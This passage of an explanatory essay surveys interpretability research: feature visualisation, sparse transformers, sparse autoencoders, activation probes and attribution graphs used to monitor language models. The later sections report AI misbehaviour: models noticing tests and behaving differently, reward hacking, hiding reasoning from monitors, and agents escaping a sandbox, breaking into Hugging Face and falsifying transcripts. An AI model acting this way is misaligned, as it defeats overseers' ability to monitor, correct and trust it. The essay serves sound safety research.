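Cammarata thinks the shared feature is a sharp V shape that opens outwards. He changed activation maximisation in two ways to find it. First, he tuned the regularisers so that the search excites the neuron by the same route through the network as real photographs do. This addresses the problem that Geirhos and colleagues found in the unaltered GoogLeNet. Leiphone adds that the older search picked up whiskers and fur because ImageNet has so many pictures of animals, which made the neuron look like an animal detector.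 Second, he also looked at what suppresses the neuron most.

Fox faces, flames and the spreading jets of a fireboat excite the neuron, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. The flames and jets are the best evidence that it responds to V shapes, because "cats and cars" would not have predicted them. Plain drawings of a V, or photographs of cats with the V edited out, would test the idea more directly. V shapes should also explain the response to cat legs, but this is less obvious than for the faces.

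The other famous case comes from *Zoom In*, a 2020 article by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues that introduced superposition. They found a car neuron whose output went to several neurons in the next layer that seemed to detect dogs, and concluded that the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons to save space. Since a dog and a car seldom appear in the same spot, a later neuron could detect the car from the dog neurons' combined activity.

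This explanation requires some later neuron to use the combination, and Cammarata now reports that none does. He traced gradients and switched off parts of the circuit, and found that the "dog" neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. That information helps in recognising both cars and dogs, and it passes to the detectors for each. The neurons had looked like dog detectors because activation maximisation kept producing images of dogs, which are far more common than cars in the training pictures. Cammarata says he never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no published one.

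If he is right about both cases, activation maximisation gave misleading results on a small network, and researchers mistook the method's error for a property of the network. That would not refute superposition in general, because toy models and directions that are easier to describe than neurons also support the theory.

Some of InceptionV1's neurons remain hard to summarise even with Cammarata's explanation of how they develop. He retrained the original architecture, followed the neurons he found hardest to interpret, and concluded that they were expanding to respond to features close to those they already detected. Leiphone illustrates this with a neuron that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers and spreads to other yellow things, then round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. Each step makes sense, and a record of training can confirm the order of the steps. But as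 with the "John" neuron, predicting when it will fire requires knowing the whole list.

The vision results so far rest on Cammarata's own training runs. DeepTech noted on 16 October 2026 that nobody had independently reproduced the results. In November, Shone and Dunlap, and also inneratom-ai, tested related claims, but on language models, which the other half of the essay covers. Cammarata has put the retrained vision network online, where others can inspect its neurons.

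### Transformers with most weights at zero

Nearly all the weights in an ordinary transformer are nonzero, so every neuron takes a little input from every number in the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers with a strict limit on the number of nonzero weights. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero, so each neuron ended up with only a few connections. Mixture-of-experts models, by contrast, have almost no zero weights.

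Gao and colleagues measured readability by the size of the circuit behind a simple task. In one task, the model has to close a string in program code with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. The measurement has three parts:

1. They define a node as one row or column of a weight matrix, such as a single neuron or a single channel of an attention head. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.
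2. They prune the model to the smallest circuit that still reaches a loss of 0.15 on the task, which means that it typically gives the right token a probability of about 86%.
3. They count what remains.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI experiment finds that sparse models could give AI builders the tools* quotes the main result, that the sparse models' circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models with comparable pretraining loss. Matching the loss is important because a weaker model could have smaller circuits simply by doing less. Many of the nodes also corresponded to natural concepts. In the task with quotation marks, one neuron detects that a string has opened and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head then copies this information to the end of the string.

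*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* found that, with the total number of parameters fixed, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Larger models had smaller circuits at the same capability, or more capability at the same circuit size. Extra parameters therefore made models easier to interpret in this design, probably because spreading a fixed number of connections over more neurons lets each neuron do less.

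The trend has only been shown for small models. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and GPT-3 has thousands of times more. One of them wrote in a post about the work that the models are extremely expensive to train and run, and thinks it unlikely that anyone will ever pretrain a frontier model this way.

Pruning looks for any small set of parts that does the task, so it may also find a circuit that works differently from the intact model. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post from Anthropic's fellowship programme, replicated the main results and presented evidence that this happens. If it does, the size of a pruned circuit would understate how much of the model someone has to read.

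### Eight active neurons per layer

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, left the weights alone and limited how many neurons can be active. In their model, each MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

where TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. They trained 35 versions of a five-layer model on short children's stories. The versions differed only in the number of neurons per layer, from 256 to 16,384, and in K, which was 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited. All 35 had the same starting seed and saw the same text in the same order. Most of the analysis concerns a version with 8,192 neurons per layer, of which eight can be active at a time.

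To score a model, GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 random neurons based on the passages that activate it most. It then used only that description to sort 20 new passages into ten that activate the neuron and ten that don't. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
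| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, eight active | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The three dense models differ only in width, so they provide a rare clean test of size in language models. The score rose by 0.10 with 32 times as many neurons, though the intervals of neighbouring rows overlap. Superposition predicts a rise if a model gains neurons faster than it gains features worth storing, which is plausible for children's stories. Limiting the active neurons at the same width added another 0.20, about twice the gain from the 32-fold increase in width.

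Some of that gain may come from how the test works. Weak activations are the hardest to describe, and TopK sets most of them to zero, so descriptions of the sparse model's neurons have fewer hard cases to cover. Leaving these activations out is fair, because once set to zero they have no effect on the model. But the neurons' main functions may have become clearer by less than the scores suggest.

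The constraint also has a price. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the dense one to reach the same loss. Across all 35 models, the loss was approximately

L = 1.696 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015

where M is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256. By this formula, reducing K from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the loss the same. Korznikov and colleagues think larger models could afford this, because mixture-of-experts models already add neurons without a proportional increase in computation. Nobody can tell from children's stories whether eight or even 64 active neurons per layer would be enough for legal documents and program code.

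The circuits were also small. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98, and 11 neurons alone reproduce 95% of that. One of these neurons represents hunger, and forcing its activation strongly negative made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. For 14 of 15 further prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough, with a median of 12. Each of these circuits explains one prediction, whereas Gao and colleagues looked for circuits that handle a whole task.

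Because the model's units are known, it can also be used to test whether sparse autoencoders find them. Korznikov and colleagues gave an autoencoder the right number of entries and the right number of active ones. It reconstructed the layer's output with an error of only 3.8% but recovered the units that produced it poorly. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's true output vector and the closest learned direction was 0.465, where 1 would be a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709.

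In another experiment relevant to Cammarata's ten neurons, Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer to imitate the sparse one, and each dense neuron ended up combining about 150 sparse neurons. Compression produced superposition in this experiment, while in layer 3b of InceptionV1 it produced broader concepts. One difference is that the dense layer had to reproduce everything the sparse layer did, including its rare features, whereas Cammarata's network only had to classify photographs and could give up detail. Another is that the features of text are rarer than curves. Cammarata would ask whether the combined neurons are related, which the count of 150 does not show.

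### A model trained on a list of concepts

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs built the explanation into the model. Its team includes Julius Adebayo, who led the tests of saliency maps on scrambled networks. Their software first extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merged them into just over 33,000 concepts. A second model then labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with these concepts, passage by passage.

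The language model has an extra module between its last layer and the matrix that scores the next token. The module splits the final vector into labelled concepts, a part for information that the list doesn't cover, and a remainder. The score of a token y is then an exact sum:

score(y) = Σᵢ cᵢ (eᵢ · W_y) + unlabelled part + remainder

Here cᵢ is how strongly concept i is present, eᵢ is the concept's vector, and W_y is the vector for token y. If "contract law" is present at 0.8 and eᵢ · W_y is 2.5 for the token "herein", the concept adds 2 to the score of "herein", and removing it lowers the score by exactly 2. This exact match is not guaranteed for a concept vector fitted after training.

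The team trained models with and without the module across a 1,000-fold range of compute. Some were ordinary language models. Others were diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one. The module made the models slightly worse by a fixed amount that did not grow with compute. Four measures of interpretability improved:

- how accurately the model predicts which concepts are present
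- how cleanly it separates labelled from unlabelled information
- how much of its prediction goes through concepts instead of the remainder
- how well the concept vectors match the meaning of their labels

The team used curves fitted to the small models to predict the results for Steerling-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. The predicted loss was within 0.11 of the actual loss, and three of the four interpretability measures were also close to their predicted values. Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute.

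These measures mostly show how closely the model matches its list of concepts. Training rewards the model for predicting the concept labels, and larger models with more data usually get better at whatever training rewards. The labels come from another model, so a better score can mean that Steerling-8B agrees more closely with that model, without anyone being better able to predict what Steerling-8B will do. The team had people judge whether the concepts make sense, but that doesn't guarantee that the model uses them as people do. For example, the value of "contract law" could also carry information about a document's age, which the label would not reveal.

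The exact sum shows what each concept contributes to the output and lets people change that contribution, but it covers only the last step. At 8 billion parameters, the module accounts for 4% of the model, and an ordinary transformer determines which concepts are present. A user can learn that "contract law" raised the score of "herein" and still not know why the model detected contract law in the passage.

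Compute also depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training text, so the improvement cannot be attributed to size alone. The matched models without the module have no concept scores to compare, but they could help test whether the module also makes the inner layers more readable. Researchers could describe neurons in the inner layers of both kinds of model and test the descriptions on new text, as Korznikov and colleagues did. If the module does help, the descriptions should predict the neurons' activity better in the models that have it.

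## What laboratories use on their largest models

Most of the interpretability tools that companies report using on their largest language models descend from activation maximisation, saliency maps and concept vectors, which were made for image networks. The companies monitor users' requests with probes, which are concept vectors used as detectors. Attribution graphs estimate how a model's internal features contribute to its output, as saliency maps did for pixels. Instead of using activation maximisation, researchers now collect text that strongly activates part of a model, or have an AI describe the activations in words.

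### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), hoping they would turn any activation into something readable. Nobody knows a model's true features, so the team could not check directly whether SAEs had found them. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore tested SAEs on the practical task of recognising when a user wants help with something harmful.

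Smith and colleagues used the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts. They modified some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to trick a model into complying, such as telling it to play a character. They turned others into harmless tasks, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks. They expected SAEs to have an advantage here, because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

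The SAEs did worse than an ordinary linear probe, which ranked the unfamiliar prompts almost perfectly, scoring 0.999 on the measure AxBench used for detection. The best single SAE feature could not properly separate the training examples. About 20 features together could, and they worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The SAE had also lost information. A linear probe that read the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations scored about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar ones.

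Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the SAE had missed the concept of harmful intent or whether Gemma has no such single concept and the probe had combined many others. Either way, labelled examples yielded a useful direction that the SAE did not provide, as in AxBench. The SAE did help reveal a flaw in the data. One of its best features for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks, and only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team corrected this before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a parallel study, found that simpler methods could also expose such flaws, and that adding SAEs to simple classifiers brought no consistent gain.

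Goodfire objects that tests of this kind may underrate how well SAEs work in real use, because they mostly use clean labels and data close to the training data. This objection applies less to the DeepMind test, because DeepMind deliberately changed both the datasets and the jailbreaks.

DeepMind's team gave SAEs a lower priority and later adopted the pragmatic agenda that Nanda and his colleagues described. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists the team's reasons, including persistent SAE errors and models that compensate when researchers switch off one of their parts. It also says that most existing methods struggle with behaviour that involves large models, complex environments, independent action and long written reasoning. Because the models that act independently over many steps are usually also large, the team's experience cannot separate the effect of size from the effects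 of these other factors.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* takes its main example of the new approach from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become better at noticing tests and behaved well in them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The paper acknowledges that, with such a result, it is difficult to show that subtracting the vector removed the model's awareness of the test without disturbing its behaviour in other ways.

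### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic kept the more ambitious goal for longer. In his essay on interpretability, Amodei hoped for a "brain scan" that would reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. The company aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. It had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

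In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its priorities over the past year. It had mainly aimed to understand models completely, by breaking them into readable components and describing how these interact. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its two practical aims are to detect misalignment that a model does not put into words and to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

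Reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Current models usually write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a monitor can read these. But Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey concludes that laboratories urgently need to improve and deploy "white-box" monitoring, which inspects a model's activations directly.

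The other reason is the growing number of incidents in which Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. To explain such an incident, investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

Both reasons are about what safety work needs now, and neither implies that full reverse engineering is impossible. Other companies are still interested in it. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed an acquisition or partnership with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

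### Probes on live traffic

Probes are attractive as monitors because they use activations the model already computes. Checking every request with a second model of similar ability could double serving costs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of using a language model instead. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs on publicly available versions of Gemini.

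The simplest probe failed on long prompts. It gives each token the score w · h and averages the scores over the whole prompt:

score = (1/n) Σⱼ w · hⱼ

Suppose a 900,000-token prompt contains an attack of 100 tokens that score 5 each, and every other token scores −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as without the attack. Using the highest score instead of the average avoids this, but with so many tokens, one is likely to score high by chance. The version that Kramár and colleagues selected calculates a weighted average for each window of ten tokens and uses the highest.

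The table compares these probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to do the same task. In the weighted error, a false alarm on an everyday request counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare.

| Classifier | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks rewritten as stories | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
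| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Probe using highest scores | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models they tested, but its weighted error was 2.50%, higher than that of Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they used the probe to classify the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Flash, the error was lower than with either alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash. However, the uncertainty ranges are wide and overlap.

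The selected probe missed twice as many of the rewritten attacks as Flash did. A laboratory with unlimited compute might well prefer Flash, so the use of probes in Gemini is evidence of their efficiency more than of superior accuracy. The better probes are also harder to interpret than a concept vector, because they pass each activation through a small MLP before scoring it, and no single direction in the model's activations stands for "cyberattack".

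Anthropic tested a similar combination in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). A linear probe reads the activations at all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 and flags exchanges for further checking. The system then averages the probe's score with a small language model's score. It resisted jailbreaks better than a set of separate classifiers that used more compute. The probe alone almost matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5.

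Methods that run on live traffic must also be fast. *Undercurrent* (2026), a system for running probes on live traffic, lets some probes stop a request before the model writes its next token. The others run alongside the model, and if one is too slow, it loses data instead of delaying the answer. Integrated gradients needs many gradient calculations for every output token, so it could not work under these conditions, however accurate it was.

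### Attribution graphs

A probe can raise an alarm but does not explain how the model arrived at its answer. Anthropic's attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), attempt this for one prompt at a time. Building one takes four steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLPs using a large dictionary of features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
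2. Run the prompt through the original model and record where each attention head looks. Keep these attention patterns fixed, replace the MLPs with the features, and add error terms that make up for any difference from the original activations.
3. Calculate how much each active feature directly contributes to every later feature and to the output.
4. Remove features and connections that contribute little, group features with similar meanings by hand, and test the resulting explanation by changing features in the original model.

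The contribution of feature s to feature t is the activation of s multiplied by a gradient:

contribution = aₛ × ∂zₜ/∂aₛ

Here zₜ is the total input to feature t. The formula applies gradient × input, one of the older saliency methods, to features instead of pixels or words. The method works better here because fixing the attention patterns and replacing the MLPs makes zₜ a weighted sum of what the earlier features contribute. The gradient is then exact for changes of any size, so saturation cannot distort it.

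The method achieves this exactness by leaving parts of the computation unexplained. The graph does not show why the attention heads attended to particular tokens, and the error terms cannot be interpreted. Goodfire replicated the method on a simple task in which a model must complete a range of years with a later year. Its best transcoder had an average of 79 active features and reached a token accuracy of only 59%, which was consistent with Anthropic's results.

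The best-known successful graph traces how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. As Amodei describes it, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with "capital" leads to Austin. Other graphs showed a model planning rhymes in advance. But Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried. Those prompts were mostly short, while the incidents that now concern laboratories involve long series of actions. Amodei expected a model to contain millions of circuits and said Anthropic was working on ways to find them automatically.

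### From top examples to written descriptions

Researchers now use strongly activating text mainly to check what a feature or direction means. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) is about reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task without doing what its developers wanted, for example by copying an answer key. Goodfire found this in 50% to 96% of attempts by three of the most capable open models, depending on the model and the benchmark. It then used a difference of means on simple made-up code examples to find a direction that accompanies the behaviour.

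Goodfire searched internet text for the passages that most activate the direction, to see what it represents. One described manufacturers who design computers to be fast only in speed tests, and another described an image program that cheated by hiding information in a faint signal. Neither resembles the code examples, so the direction seems to represent something like gaming a test rather than a quirk of those examples. Top examples can still mislead, as the BERT study showed. The title's claim that models "know" they are cheating also goes further than the evidence, because a model could represent the idea of cheating without applying it to its own behaviour. A firmer result is that the probes caught cases that monitors reading the models' written reasoning had missed.

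When a dictionary has millions of features, people cannot read the examples for each one, so an AI reads them. Smith and colleagues used a version of the procedure that Bills and colleagues had applied to GPT-2 XL, and gave the AI examples that activated a feature more weakly as well as those that activated it most strongly.

Smith and colleagues warn that an average over all features can make a dictionary seem more readable than it is. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 features are readable but each is active on only one token in 1,000, while the other ten are unreadable and active on every second token. Then 99% of the features are readable, but about five of the six features active on a typical token are not. They therefore recommend also weighting each feature by how often it is active. Counts of readable neurons could be misleading in the same way.

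Anthropic has also trained models to describe whole activation vectors. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn an activation vector h into a written description, and the other learns to produce a reconstruction, ĥ, from the description alone. Training reduces the error ‖h − ĥ‖², as in an SAE, but the information passes through ordinary text instead of a list of features. Nobody has to name a concept in advance. Because the describer starts as a copy of the model, it becomes more capable as the model does, but it also needs more compute.

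Anthropic used these descriptions to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. In a separate benchmark, AI agents with the descriptions were better than agents without them at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

The training rewards descriptions that help the second copy reconstruct the vector accurately, whether or not they are true, so a description could mix correct statements with invented ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they confirmed the audit's findings with other methods. Because the descriptions need such confirmation, they work better as leads than as proof.

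The same laboratory also uses simpler readouts such as the J-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that a newer version of the J-lens more reliably shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. The laboratory still works on SAEs too. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of June 2026 calls them a valuable tool and presents a version that averages over a turn of conversation.

### What outsiders can check

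Laboratories choose which results to publish, and outsiders don't know how many probes or audits failed. DeepMind's report on SAEs is unusual because it is mainly about a failure. Outsiders also cannot repeat the work on closed models, because it requires access to the activations. The monitor in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) works with one model and one fixed policy, and was trained on labels from an AI judge. Its developers have not established whether it transfers to other deployed systems or would catch a model that tries to evade it.

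Open models allow independent checks, and Goodfire's three are among the most capable. But as testingthewaters points out, nobody outside the laboratories knows whether results from open models carry over to closed ones with unpublished architectures, although some probably do.

Outside investigators may have little to work with. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and a message board the agents had used. The agents had looked for ways to alter their transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of those it evaluated.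 The words "activation" and "interpretability" do not occur in METR's 91-page report. METR could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers no longer had access to it either.
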